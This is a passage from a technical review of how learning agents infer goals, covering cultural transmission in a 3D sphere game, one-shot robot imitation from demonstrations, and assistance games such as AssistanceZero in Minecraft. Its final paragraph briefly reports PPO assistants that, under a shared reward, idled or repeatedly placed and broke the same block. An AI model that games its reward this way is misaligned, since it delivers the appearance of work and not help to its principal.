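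*Automatic domain randomization* keeps the agent from reaching this phase by making the tasks harder as it improves. OpenAI used the technique to train a robot hand in simulation, widening the range of conditions as the hand's performance improved. Bhoopchand and colleagues widen the range based on cultural transmission instead. Raw scores would be misleading because everyone scores lower in a larger world. Dividing by the expert's score removes most of this effect.

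The method controls seven properties of the task. Five describe the terrain and its obstacles, and the other two are the bot's speed and how often it appears or disappears. Each property has a range from which the program draws values, and each end of the range can move. To decide whether to move the upper end of range $i$, the program sets that property to its current maximum, measures the average cultural transmission $\bar c$ in such worlds, and applies the rule

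$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i^H + \Delta_i & \text{if } \bar c > 0.85,\\ \phi_i^H - \Delta_i & \text{if } \bar c < 0.75,\\ \phi_i^H & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\phi_i^H$ is the upper end and $\Delta_i$ a fixed step. The lower end moves in the opposite direction. A pure follower that only matches the bot has a value of 0.75, so following alone is not enough to widen the ranges. The agent has to remember something as well.

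The main run lasted more than 300 hours at about four million steps per hour, for a total of at least 1.2 billion steps, or about 670,000 episodes. The ranges stayed narrow for roughly the first 100 hours, until the agent had learned to follow and remember in simple worlds. They then widened at different times as the agent learned to jump over obstacles or cross bumpy ground.

The gradual widening was important. Agents that faced the hardest worlds from the beginning barely learned, and those that trained on a uniform mixture of easy and hard worlds reached only about half the cultural transmission of agents whose tasks grew harder step by step. The variety that ordinary domain randomization provides was therefore not enough on its own in complex worlds.

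The expert always knows the right order during this training, so the agent gets a lot of practice trusting an expert but none doubting one. Bhoopchand and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest training with a variety of experts, including some that make mistakes or pursue other goals.

### How well the skill carried over

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested recall in episodes divided into ten stretches of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. An agent trained without dropout could no longer solve the task once the expert left. The full agent's score stayed good for several stretches, whether it had watched the bot or the recorded human, although no training episode had lasted longer than two stretches. With the recorded human as demonstrator, its cultural transmission reached 0.85 on held-out tasks with four spheres and no obstacles, but was lower on tasks with five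 spheres.

To test other kinds of worlds, the researchers let the expert demonstrate for 900 steps and then hid it for another 900. They divided the agent's total score by what the expert earned in its 900 steps, so an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2. The agent remembered well in most of the worlds they tried, including some outside the training ranges. Its result fell below 1 on very rough, large terrain with dense obstacles. Larger worlds were particularly hard, probably because the expert takes longer to complete a cycle, so the agent has to remember more steps before it has seen the whole order.

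The number of spheres had a similar effect. The full agent had trained on games with five spheres, and it could remember the order in all of these games, however often the path crossed itself. It could also remember the order with four spheres, and with six when the path had no crossings. With six spheres and many crossings, it could still follow the expert perfectly but couldn't reliably remember the order.

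People make errors that scripted bots don't, so the agent's tolerance of errors also matters. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports tests that added random noise, which the agent had never encountered in training, to the bot's movements. The agent could still recall the correct order with up to about 30% noise and follow successfully with up to 50%, beyond which the bot itself was no longer useful as a guide. In the grid game, agents that trained with imperfect experts also outscored agents that learned alone, although only one of the five runs surpassed its experts.

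Random noise in the bot's movements is a mild test, because the bot still spends most of its time on the right path and repeats the cycle, which gives the agent several chances to see the correct order. A person who has misunderstood the task makes the same mistake every time. When the bot consistently demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating that order after the bot had left.

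### What the agent copied

Another possible explanation for the agent's success with an expert is that the mere presence of a second player might prompt it to start trying spheres, after which it could find the order on its own. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed an animal-research test that dates back to a 1965 study of budgerigars. The experimenter chooses a task with two equally good solutions and demonstrates only one of them. If the observers mostly use the solution they saw, they must have learned it from the demonstration.

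GoalCycle3D already has two such solutions, since both directions around the cycle earn the same reward. The researchers ran pairs of episodes in which the bot went around one way and then the other. An agent that worked out the order for itself would match the bot's direction about half the time. Over 1,000 trials, the agent matched it in every correct cycle it completed, a preference that the reward can't explain.

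The test shows that information passed from the expert to the agent, but not what the agent remembered. It may have stored the order of the colors, which the game rewards, or a route through that particular terrain. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the spheres stay where they are. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears, while keeping the order the same, so that an agent that had stored a route would go to the wrong places. They don't report trying this. The difference matters for goal inference because a household robot could memorize a path from the sink to a drawer without learning that the spoons belong with the forks.

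The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect from the agent's 512 memory units whether the expert was present. The classifier put more than 90% of its weight on a few units, whose activity changed sharply when the expert disappeared. Agents trained without the attention loss had no such units, which supports the view that the loss made the network represent other players.

Another unit became active whenever the agent entered a sphere and stayed active until it left, even if the sphere earned nothing. Losing a point weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when it was with a bot that made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the unit tracks whether the agent expects a reward. If so, the bot's presence kept the agent's expectations high even as its score fell, which would help explain why it followed wrong demonstrations. The evidence is weak because this interpretation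 is based on a single unit in a handful of episodes.

### Beyond the sphere world

Bhoopchand and colleagues say, with qualifications, that their method would not work outside GoalCycle3D. It needs tasks that a program can vary freely and an expert that the agent can watch and that the designers can hide from it. The game also has convenient features that a kitchen lacks. Episodes are short, all the spheres are visible, every mistake can be undone, and the correct order stays the same throughout an episode.

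People can also show others what they want without demonstrating a whole task. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) draw on developmental psychology to list other ways, such as pointing at an object or swapping roles in a shared task. They built a set of grid worlds with scripted partners to study these skills. They ask, for example, whether an agent that has learned to use a pointing gesture in some situations can use it in new ones. They argue that people, unlike objects, have changing moods, knowledge and preferences, and that agents will probably need very different training to deal with people.

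The need for a scripted expert is another obstacle, because for most real tasks nobody can write one. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) has agents learn from an earlier generation of trained agents instead. The new agents become less likely to see their predecessors from one trial to the next, which serves the same purpose as expert dropout. Performance improved over the generations in several settings. The first generation still has to learn without a demonstrator, and later generations can inherit its mistakes as well as its skills.

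Agents showed no cultural transmission in the more open-ended environment of *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), where they scored by reaching a variety of achievements. The expert averaged 15.84 achievements per episode. Agents that could see the expert averaged 14.44, or 15.44 with an additional loss like the one in the grid game, and agents that couldn't see it did about as well. The cultural transmission metric was −0.056 ± 0.083 without the loss and −0.010 ± 0.080 with it.

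The researchers then checked whether the agents had been close enough to see each other, since copying is impossible otherwise. Another possible reason is that the expert knew hardly anything the agents couldn't find out for themselves. The formula and the reported scores imply that the solitary agents averaged about 15.4 achievements, so even an agent that exactly matched the expert in both other conditions would have had a value of only about 0.03. In GoalCycle3D, the designers had made sure that the expert knew things the agents couldn't find out alone.

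## Training a robot policy to take a recorded demonstration as its instruction

The agent in the sphere world has to find its demonstrator, keep up with it and remember the route. A robot doesn't have to do this if a person records the whole task once. The robot's policy receives the complete recording as an input, together with its current camera images, and has to do the same task in a scene where the objects are in different places. The recording stays available throughout, so the designers don't need expert dropout. The person who makes the recording is also a principal in the full sense, because they want the robot to do the task for them.

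Researchers call this *one-shot imitation* when the robot gets a single demonstration, and *in-context imitation learning* when the policy's weights stay fixed. The network usually trains without a reward, by learning to predict recorded robot movements. This avoids a long period of trial and error, but the training doesn't check whether a movement achieved what the person wanted.

### Pairs of demonstrations

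The training data consist of many tasks with at least two demonstrations of each. At every training step, the program picks a task and uses one demonstration, $d$, as the context and another, $d'$, as the target. The network receives $d$ and the robot's observation $o'_t$ from one moment of $d'$, and it has to output the action $a'_t$ that the robot took at that moment. The simplest imitation loss is the squared error

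$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o'_t, d) - a'_t \rVert^2\right],$$

where the average runs over tasks and pairs of demonstrations. Because the objects lie in different places in the two recordings, repeating the movements in $d$ usually gives a large error. The network does better if it uses what the two demonstrations have in common. At test time, a demonstration of a new task replaces $d$, and the robot's live observations replace $o'_t$.

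The network may ignore $d$ if the scene alone reveals the task, as Yin and colleagues' analysis of meta-training implies. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *ICLR*) made sure that several tasks were possible from the starting position of each of their 825 training demonstrations. Their robot arm learned 15 tasks of poking toys or putting objects into containers. It succeeded in 71.7% of trials on six new poking tasks and scored 60.0% on six new placing tasks, where picking up the right object earned half credit. An earlier method with a similar network scored 48.3% and 22.5%.

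The main difference is that the new network first predicts five points in the camera image that the gripper will pass through, and then predicts the action. These points also show why an attempt failed. Nguyen and colleagues examined 20 failures on one poking task and 20 on one placing task. The predicted path led to the wrong object or container in 45% of the poking failures and 40% of the placing failures. In the rest, the robot aimed for the right object or container but made a mistake in the movement. A robot's success rate can therefore understate how often its policy has identified the goal.

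### The first one-shot policies

Yan Duan and others introduced one-shot imitation with neural networks in 2017, using simulated block stacking. Their network used attention to select moments of the demonstration and blocks on the table. Attention is a mechanism that weights the parts of an input by their relevance to the next output. The network took the blocks' positions as input and couldn't work from camera images.

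In the same year, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained a policy that worked from images. Their policy doesn't take the demonstration as an input. It takes a gradient step on it,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_d(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the policy's error on $d$ and $\alpha$ the step size. Training then adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ so that the adapted weights $\theta'$ give a low error on $d'$. This is meta-training, but the learning at test time happens in the weights and not in context.

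Finn and colleagues' method used about 1,300 training demonstrations to teach a real robot to put an object it was holding into the right one of three containers. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials with new objects, but only 68% when the demonstration was a video without the arm's movements. Two policies that took the demonstration as an input, one of them using only its final image, scored 25% because they picked containers arbitrarily.

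Most recent systems have nevertheless returned to fixed weights. Much larger datasets have made it easier to learn from the input, and changing the weights can damage skills the robot already has. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three ordinary robot policies on 50 demonstrations of a new task. Afterward, the policies kept at most 43% of their performance on tasks they had already mastered.

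### Finding the relevant part of the recording

A demonstration may last hundreds of time steps and include several camera views, which is a lot for a network to process before every movement. *ContextFlow* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps eight moments from each camera's video and 128 samples each of the joint positions and actions. It compresses these into a fixed number of vectors that the policy can use while it acts. The policy produces a short run of movements at a time by *flow matching*, meaning it has learned to turn random noise into suitable actions in a few steps.

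On four new tasks in LIBERO, a common simulation of household manipulation, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials with one demonstration per task. A comparable policy that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on one demonstration reached 72.5%. The new tasks combined familiar movements with new objects or positions, and the researchers claim only this kind of generalization. On new tasks from a set in which all tasks share the same scene, so the policy can't infer the goal from the scene, the success rate was 0%. It rose to 29% after the researchers added 90 tasks to the training data.

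Chen and colleagues concentrate on timing. A person usually works faster than a robot, so the halfway point of the video may not match the halfway point of the robot's attempt. Their policy first estimates how far the robot has progressed and selects the matching part of the video. It then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next and works out the actions from these predicted images. On new tasks, the policy succeeded in 21% of trials when it received the entire video, 29% when it received the part that matched by clock time, and 45% when it received the part that matched by progress. In the full method, the movements that the network learns to predict are also aligned with the video's progress, which raised success to 62%. The robot also gets a written instruction, but the best system that had only the instruction scored 45 points lower than the full method.

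In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on about 21,300 pairs in which a human and a robot do the same thing at the same moment. Some pairs came from people who watched recordings of a robot and re-enacted them in step. Others came from a video generator that replaced the robot arms with human hands. The policy reads a short window of the demonstration video, and the window moves forward as the robot works. When the researchers instead paired robot movements with a different recording of the same task, the average score on six new tasks fell from 83.5 to 41.3 out of 100.

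In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on pairs of human recordings. The network learned to predict one person's movements and future camera images from another person's demonstration of a similar movement in the same kind of task. They then trained it on a small set of robot recordings. Human recordings are cheaper to collect because nobody has to operate a robot.

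| Study | Training data | New tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Four sets of simulated tasks | Four simulated tasks with familiar movements | 73.5% success |
| Ding and colleagues | 1,318 real robot recordings | Six real tasks with familiar movements | 20% to 60% success |
| Chen and colleagues | 193,462 robot recordings and 5,847 human videos | Real tasks that need new skills | 62% success |
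| Xiang and colleagues | 21,300 human-robot pairs | Six real tasks | 83.5 out of 100, with partial credit |
| Park and colleagues | 11 million pairs of human clips, then 253 robot recordings | Simulated tasks in new layouts | 40.8% success |

These results aren't enough to rank the methods, because a "new task" can mean anything from a different fruit in the same basket to a skill absent from the training data.

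A language model can use a demonstration without any of this training. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot by calling ready-made skills. They divided one demonstration into stages and short clips that the model could look up. This raised success on a harder version of LIBERO from 92.6% to 96.5%. On long tasks with objects in swapped positions, the model succeeded in 72% of episodes without a video, 66% with the whole video and 84% with clips on request. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model did much better with access to the relevant part than with the whole recording. However, the researchers gave the model the goal in words and, when that goal differed from the demonstrated one, also told it which parts of the demonstration no longer applied.

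### Which task, which goal or which path

A policy can succeed without learning much from a demonstration if it recognizes which of its known tasks the demonstration shows and then does that task in its usual way. Researchers who study language models call this *task recognition*, and contrast it with *task learning*, in which the model learns something new from the examples in its prompt. A robot could learn the goal from a demonstration, such as which object belongs in the drawer, or the path, meaning the order and manner of the movements.

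A policy's average success rate is weak evidence of whether it follows the demonstration. Xiang and colleagues trained a version of their policy that received no video, and it still succeeded in 46.2% of trials on seven new simulated tasks, compared with 69.5% for the full version. It was slightly better than the full version at putting bread in a basket (92.7% against 90.3%), presumably because there is only one obvious thing to do with bread and a basket. It succeeded at stacking three blocks in only 2.3% of trials, compared with 70.3% for the full version.

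Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, tested separately whether a policy follows a demonstration's goal and its path. They first swapped the demonstration for one with a different goal in the same scene. A policy trained only to predict actions from compressed demonstrations achieved the new goal in 34.1% of trials. In tasks where the robot could put away two objects in either order, the same policy followed the demonstrated order 52.2% of the time, which is about chance. It had evidently kept little from the demonstration beyond the kind of task.

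To improve on this, Liang and colleagues also had the network use the compressed demonstration to predict what the robot would see at the end of the current stage. Much of that view is predictable from the present one, so they added a penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + \mathrm{err}(C) - \mathrm{err}(C')\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{err}(C)$ is the prediction error with the right demonstrations and $\mathrm{err}(C')$ the error with wrong ones. The penalty disappears only when the wrong demonstrations make the prediction worse by at least the margin $m$. Some of them show another task, and others show the same task done differently. With these changes, the policy achieved the swapped goal in 74.9% of trials and followed the demonstrated order in 84.1%. What a policy takes from a demonstration therefore depends heavily on which differences the training penalizes it for missing.

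*Any2Act* (2026) reports a related test with six tasks. Replacing one demonstration with another of the same task hardly changed the error in the predicted actions, while replacing it with a demonstration of a different task raised the error by 59%. A policy that only recognizes tasks would also pass this test. Trials on a real robot are more informative. When the demonstration showed a different object or order from the written instruction, the policy followed the demonstration.

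Changing the demonstration's speed or the demonstrator's body makes it harder for a policy to succeed by copying movements. Park and colleagues played the demonstrations at double speed, too fast for their simulated robot to follow, in both the robot stage of training and the test. The average success rate fell from 68.3% to 54.1%, but it was only 30.7% without the training on pairs of human videos. The policy was therefore using more than the timing of the movements. In nine of ten trials on a real humanoid robot with grippers instead of hands, the policy followed a video that required the other hand. When the video showed a cup going into the left drawer, which was new to the robot, it succeeded in two of ten trials.

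Policies handle some changes to the scene better than others. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell by 4 percentage points with unfamiliar objects, 6 in a different scene, and 9 when a person moved an object during the attempt. Much the same procedure still works in all these cases. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four levels of difference between the human's scene and the robot's. For example, if the person steeps a tea bag, the robot may find the same tea bag in the same place, the tea bag in another place, loose tea leaves, or only matcha powder, which it has to stir in instead. Performance was stable over the first three levels and collapsed at the fourth, where the robot can serve the same purpose only by doing something else. Without further training, no model reached 13% success on tasks absent from training. By this test, current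 policies are much better at adapting a demonstrated procedure than at working out its purpose.

Some training methods deliberately favor the path. Xiang and colleagues were concerned that a policy would recognize the task and then do it in any way that worked. They added the loss

$$-\log \frac{\exp(-D(\hat{A}, A)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-D(\hat{A}, A_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the predicted movement, $A$ the one that matches the video, $D$ the mean squared distance between movements and $\tau$ a constant. The sum runs over $A$ and other successful recordings of the same task. The policy thus incurs a loss for moving in a way that would have achieved the goal but that the person in the video didn't use. In a task where the robot had to go through a particular gap between obstacles, this raised the score from 20 to 62 out of 100.

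The drawback of this loss appeared when a person in a video swung a cloth in a circle and tossed it at a picture frame. The policy trained with the loss reproduced the circular motion more closely but failed to toss the cloth, while the policy trained without it moved differently and made the toss. Each policy had only one attempt. In another trial, the researchers showed the full policy a video of someone passing a pen from hand to hand and putting it in a holder, but left the robot's table empty. The robot went through the whole handover with nothing in its grippers. Xiang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the policy follows the video. It also means that the policy carried out the movements without a pen or any chance of putting one in the holder.

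### Inferring a reward instead

In 2018, Kelvin Xu and others used the two-demonstration scheme to train a network that outputs a reward instead of an action. Their method, meta-learned inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a person takes a path $\tau = (s_1, s_2, \dots)$ with probability

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t)\right),$$

so that paths with a higher total reward are more likely. As in Finn and colleagues' method, the network takes gradient steps on the demonstration it receives. These raise the reward of the states the person visited and lower the reward of states that the current estimate wrongly makes attractive. Meta-training chooses starting weights from which a few such steps give a reward that also explains other demonstrations of the task.

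The starting weights act as a prior over goals, which matters a lot when there is only one demonstration, because many goals can explain it. Someone who carries a cup to a shelf, going around a vase, may care only about where the cup ends up, or may also want the robot to keep away from the vase. The path fits either reward, and it also fits a reward that is the same everywhere, under which every path is equally good. Experience with other tasks can make some of these explanations much more plausible than others.

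An explicit reward is most useful when the robot needs to move quite differently in the new scene than the person did in the demonstration. If the vase is gone, a planner with a reward for getting the cup onto the shelf will find the direct route, whereas a policy trained to imitate may still make the detour. The same reward can work for a one-armed robot after a two-handed demonstration, provided the reward depends on the objects and not the person's posture. Designers can also check which states the reward favors before the robot moves, or compare several rewards that fit the demonstration.

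The drawback of inferring a reward is that the robot still has to work out how to move. Finn and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning needs additional robot experience to optimize the reward, either for trial and error or for learning a model of the environment. Xu's method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly during training to find which states each estimated reward would lead to. This is manageable for navigation on a map but much harder for wringing out a towel. Errors can also have different consequences. A policy that imitates tends to stay close to movements in its training data, while a planner looks for whatever scores highest, including states that no demonstration reached and where the reward is little more than a guess.

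For these reasons, a direct policy is the better choice when the demonstrated procedure will still work with small adjustments, or when the person cares how the task is done and that is hard to express as a reward. A reward is more useful when the robot has a good simulator and the scenes vary widely. Predicting the robot's future camera images or the gripper's path, as Chen and Nguyen and their colleagues do, gives designers something to inspect without a separate planner, but the prediction describes one way of doing the task and doesn't specify which other outcomes would be acceptable.

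If the person recorded the cup demonstration again without the vase, a direct route would show that the detour wasn't part of the goal. A method that weighs possible rewards can use this evidence, but current policies may not benefit as much from more demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues' robot, given the task of putting a tomato in a gray bowl, scored between 55% and 65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three, in ten trials each.

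## Training an assistant that works beside the principal

An assistant that works beside its principal has to start helping before it has seen the whole task, whereas a robot that follows a recording starts only after the person has finished demonstrating. The principal is trying to get the task done, not to teach, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the work as it happens. For example, someone helping a friend unpack after a move might see two boxes of books go to the study. The helper can then carry the third box of books there or keep watching, and either choice could turn out to be a mistake.

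*MindZero* (2026) studies this problem in a grid world where a player is assembling two colored blocks and a helper tries to help the player finish sooner. A helper that infers the goal late can't do much, while one that commits early to a wrong guess can lose a lot of time working toward the wrong goal and then changing course. If the training reward counts everything the pair achieves in a limited time, both hesitation and wrong guesses lower it, so a designer doesn't have to write a rule for when to act.

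### Two networks that learn together

In Woodward and colleagues' method, the principal and the assistant both start as untrained networks. As in the fruit game, only the principal's input includes the target. The players move at the same time and have no channel for messages, so any signal between them has to be a physical movement.

Each network learns to estimate $Q(o_t, a_t, h_t)$, the total future reward if the player takes action $a_t$, given its observation $o_t$ and its memory $h_t$. The player then takes the action with the highest estimate. Training reduces the squared error

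$$\bigl[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(o_{t+1}, a, h_{t+1}) - Q(o_t, a_t, h_t)\bigr]^2,$$

so that each estimate comes to match the reward that followed plus the best estimate for the next step. The trouble is that $r_t$ includes what the other player collected, and a network that sees only its own actions can't account for that part. For the fruit game, in which the players see images, Woodward and colleagues therefore trained a joint estimate. It adds one value for the overall situation to a separate term for each player's action. Training still became unstable in 64% of runs, compared with 75% for the simpler method.

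*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* handles two simultaneous learners by having the human player change strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. In the long run, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game. This assistant sees the reward after every round, however, which makes its task easier than that of the assistant in the fruit game.

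### What the pair learned to do

Before the fruit game, Woodward and colleagues ran three experiments with simple shapes on small grids. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Experiment | Players | Joint reward | From the principal | From the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: the principal moves freely | Principal alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |
| 1A | Both | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1B: each of the principal's moves costs 0.4 | Principal alone | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
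| 1B | Both | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 2: players see only adjacent squares | Both | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 3: one object, and the assistant knows the target half the time | Both | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The assistant's own score is a poor measure of how much it helps. In Experiment 1A it earned 1.3 points, but the joint reward rose by only 0.6, because the assistant took some objects that the principal would otherwise have collected. When the principal incurred a large penalty for moving, the assistant tripled the joint reward and did nearly all the collecting.

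In Experiment 1B, the assistant also learned from the principal when it stayed still. *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes this more fully for a simpler game on a row of five squares. Objects appear one at a time at the ends of the row, and each of the principal's moves costs 0.1. The principal collects the first object if it is the right kind. Otherwise the principal doesn't move, and the assistant infers that the other kind is right. After that the principal mostly waits, even when a good object is right next to it and the assistant has to cross the whole row. With the assistant, the principal moved about 4 times per episode instead of 29, and the reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of 10.

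The principal first learned to collect objects itself. Then the principal and the assistant learned to communicate and share the work, and finally the assistant took over most of it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, in assistance games generally, what the assistant can learn from an action depends on the human's entire policy. Staying still is informative here only because this principal would have moved if the object had been good, so a person who stands still to think would mislead the assistant.

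In Experiment 2, the assistants learned to walk with the principal until it made a revealing move. In Experiment 3, the players learned something like asking and answering a question. The assistant already knew the target in half of the episodes, so the principal had less reason to use moves to communicate it. When the assistant didn't know the target, it moved into the principal's field of view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward the object only if the assistant should collect it. The assistant averaged 0.5, which is what it would earn by collecting every good object and no bad ones.

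However, the signal was a convention between two particular networks. In one episode, an assistant that already knew the object was bad wandered into view later than usual, and the principal didn't respond. Evidently the principal treated the move as a question only at certain time steps. In Experiment 2, pairs tended to open every episode by moving in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs, so an assistant from one run was less compatible with a principal from another. Woodward and colleagues suggest starting the players at random time steps and training each assistant with many partners.

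### Why a larger game defeated ordinary reinforcement learning

The grids in these experiments held two kinds of objects, so the assistant had very little to learn. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the goal is a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each location can hold one of ten block types, including air. This allows more than $10^{400}$ goals. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment, and an episode can last 1,500 steps.

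PPO could easily train a network to build a house it had been shown. But when the goal was hidden, the network had to learn from the reward alone both to predict the house and to act on that prediction. The reward is very noisy because it includes the principal's successes and mistakes, and because a sensible guess by the assistant still loses a point when it is wrong.

### How AssistanceZero works

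Laidlaw and colleagues' alternative, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, which requires knowing the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, the result also depends on what the principal does next, and the reward depends on the principal's hidden goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict the principal's actions and the reward.

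It uses one network with memory, which reads the history $h$ of the episode so far and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the principal might take next.

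The goal head outputs 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 locations, because no network could list a probability for each of the $10^{400}$ possible houses. These numbers are enough to estimate the reward for a move because each block is scored separately.

To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible futures, adding one new position per simulation. During training it runs 100 simulations for each decision. At each step of a simulation, it picks the assistant action $a^A$ with the highest value of

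$$Q(h, a^A) + c\,\pi(a^A \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^A)},$$

where $Q$ is now the average result of that action in the simulations so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability and $c$ is a constant. The second term directs the search to actions that look promising but that it has rarely tried.

The program then draws an action for the principal from the human-action head, works out the new state of the grid, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goals:

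$$\hat R = \sum_g R(s, a^P, a^A; g)\,\hat p(g \mid h').$$

The history $h'$ includes the simulated step because the principal's actions are evidence about the goal. Suppose the goal head gives a probability of 0.8 that an empty location should hold stone and 0.2 that it should stay empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the expected reward is −0.2, and the search will tend to leave the location empty until the principal does something informative. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the value head estimates the reward from there onward, and the program updates the averages along the path. The assistant then favors the actions that the search tried most often.

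The program plays many episodes this way, stores them, and trains the network on them by reducing

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (\hat V - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(g \mid h) \\ & + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^P \mid h), \end{aligned}$$

averaged over time steps. Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The terms do the following:

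- The $\lambda_1$ term moves the policy head toward the choices that the search arrived at.
- The $\lambda_2$ term moves the value estimate $\hat V$ toward $G$, the discounted reward that the players went on to collect.
- The $\lambda_3$ term trains the goal head on the actual house, which the simulator knows even though the assistant doesn't.
- The $\lambda_4$ term keeps the goal predictions close to those the network made when it played the episode, because the goal head otherwise overfits to the houses it saw most recently.
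- The $\lambda_5$ term trains the human-action head on what the principal actually did.

### Results with a simulated player

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses not in the training set. The principal was a network that imitates recorded human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Principal's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
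| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra loss for placing the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero's help, the principal completed more of the house and took 42 fewer actions than it did alone. This result doesn't depend on running the search at test time, since the assistant built 27.3% of the house when the policy head alone chose its moves. The search is therefore useful mainly during training. Training and testing used the same simulated player, so these figures show that the assistant can handle new houses, but not whether it can handle new players. In a later study, it also reduced the work of real players.

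The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way coding tools and chatbots often are. The first learned to predict a simulated builder's next action without seeing the goal. The second was a copy of the first, fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. Working with another simulated player, they built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0%. The recordings of the expert covered only nine episodes, so this is weak evidence about what imitation could achieve with plentiful data.

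### Learning to infer and to act, together or apart

AssistanceZero has a separate training signal for inference, while PPO has to learn inference from the reward. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches more directly in a small grid world. The helper sees the first four steps of four episodes in which another agent walks to one of four goals. It then decides, in a new layout, whether to open a shortcut through a wall for that agent. Its reward is the agent's reward minus a penalty for opening the wall.

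| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Sees none of the agent's earlier behavior | −4.82 |
| Learns inference and action together from the reward | −4.66 |
| First learns to predict the agent's actions | −4.59 |
| First learns to predict the agent's goal | −4.59 |
| Receives the true goal | −4.48 |

Learning from the reward alone closed about half of the gap between an assistant that sees nothing and one that knows the goal, and learning to predict first closed about two-thirds. Prediction training also made learning faster and more consistent across the eight runs. The advantage is modest in a game this small. Predicting actions worked as well as predicting goals, which matters because recordings of what people do are much easier to get than records of what they wanted.

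Training an agent to predict the goal doesn't help much unless the agent uses the prediction to choose its actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal-prediction loss to their best PPO assistant, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. AssistanceZero's search uses the predicted goal in every decision. But AssistanceZero differs from PPO in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its success comes from separating goal prediction from action selection. AssistanceZero also needs memory. In a smaller test, it built 25.2% of the house with memory and nothing without it.

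In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a language model. They trained an assistant to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft until the predicted reply sounded satisfied, before showing it to the user. During training, another language model played the user, with requirements that the assistant couldn't see. This simulated user could also report how it would have replied to the discarded drafts, which provided more data for training the predictions. Adding a loss for predicting the user's replies raised the task score in all six comparisons, for example from 47.0 to 51.1 on coding. Reward alone barely taught the assistant to predict the user. On coding, the overlap between predicted and actual replies was 12.8 out of 100 without the prediction loss and 43.8 with it.

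### Rewarding only the assistant's own work

Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded two of the PPO assistants in the Minecraft results only for their own actions, because the reward for the principal's blocks was mostly noise to the assistant. With the full shared reward, PPO assistants either did little but move around or repeatedly placed and broke the same block.

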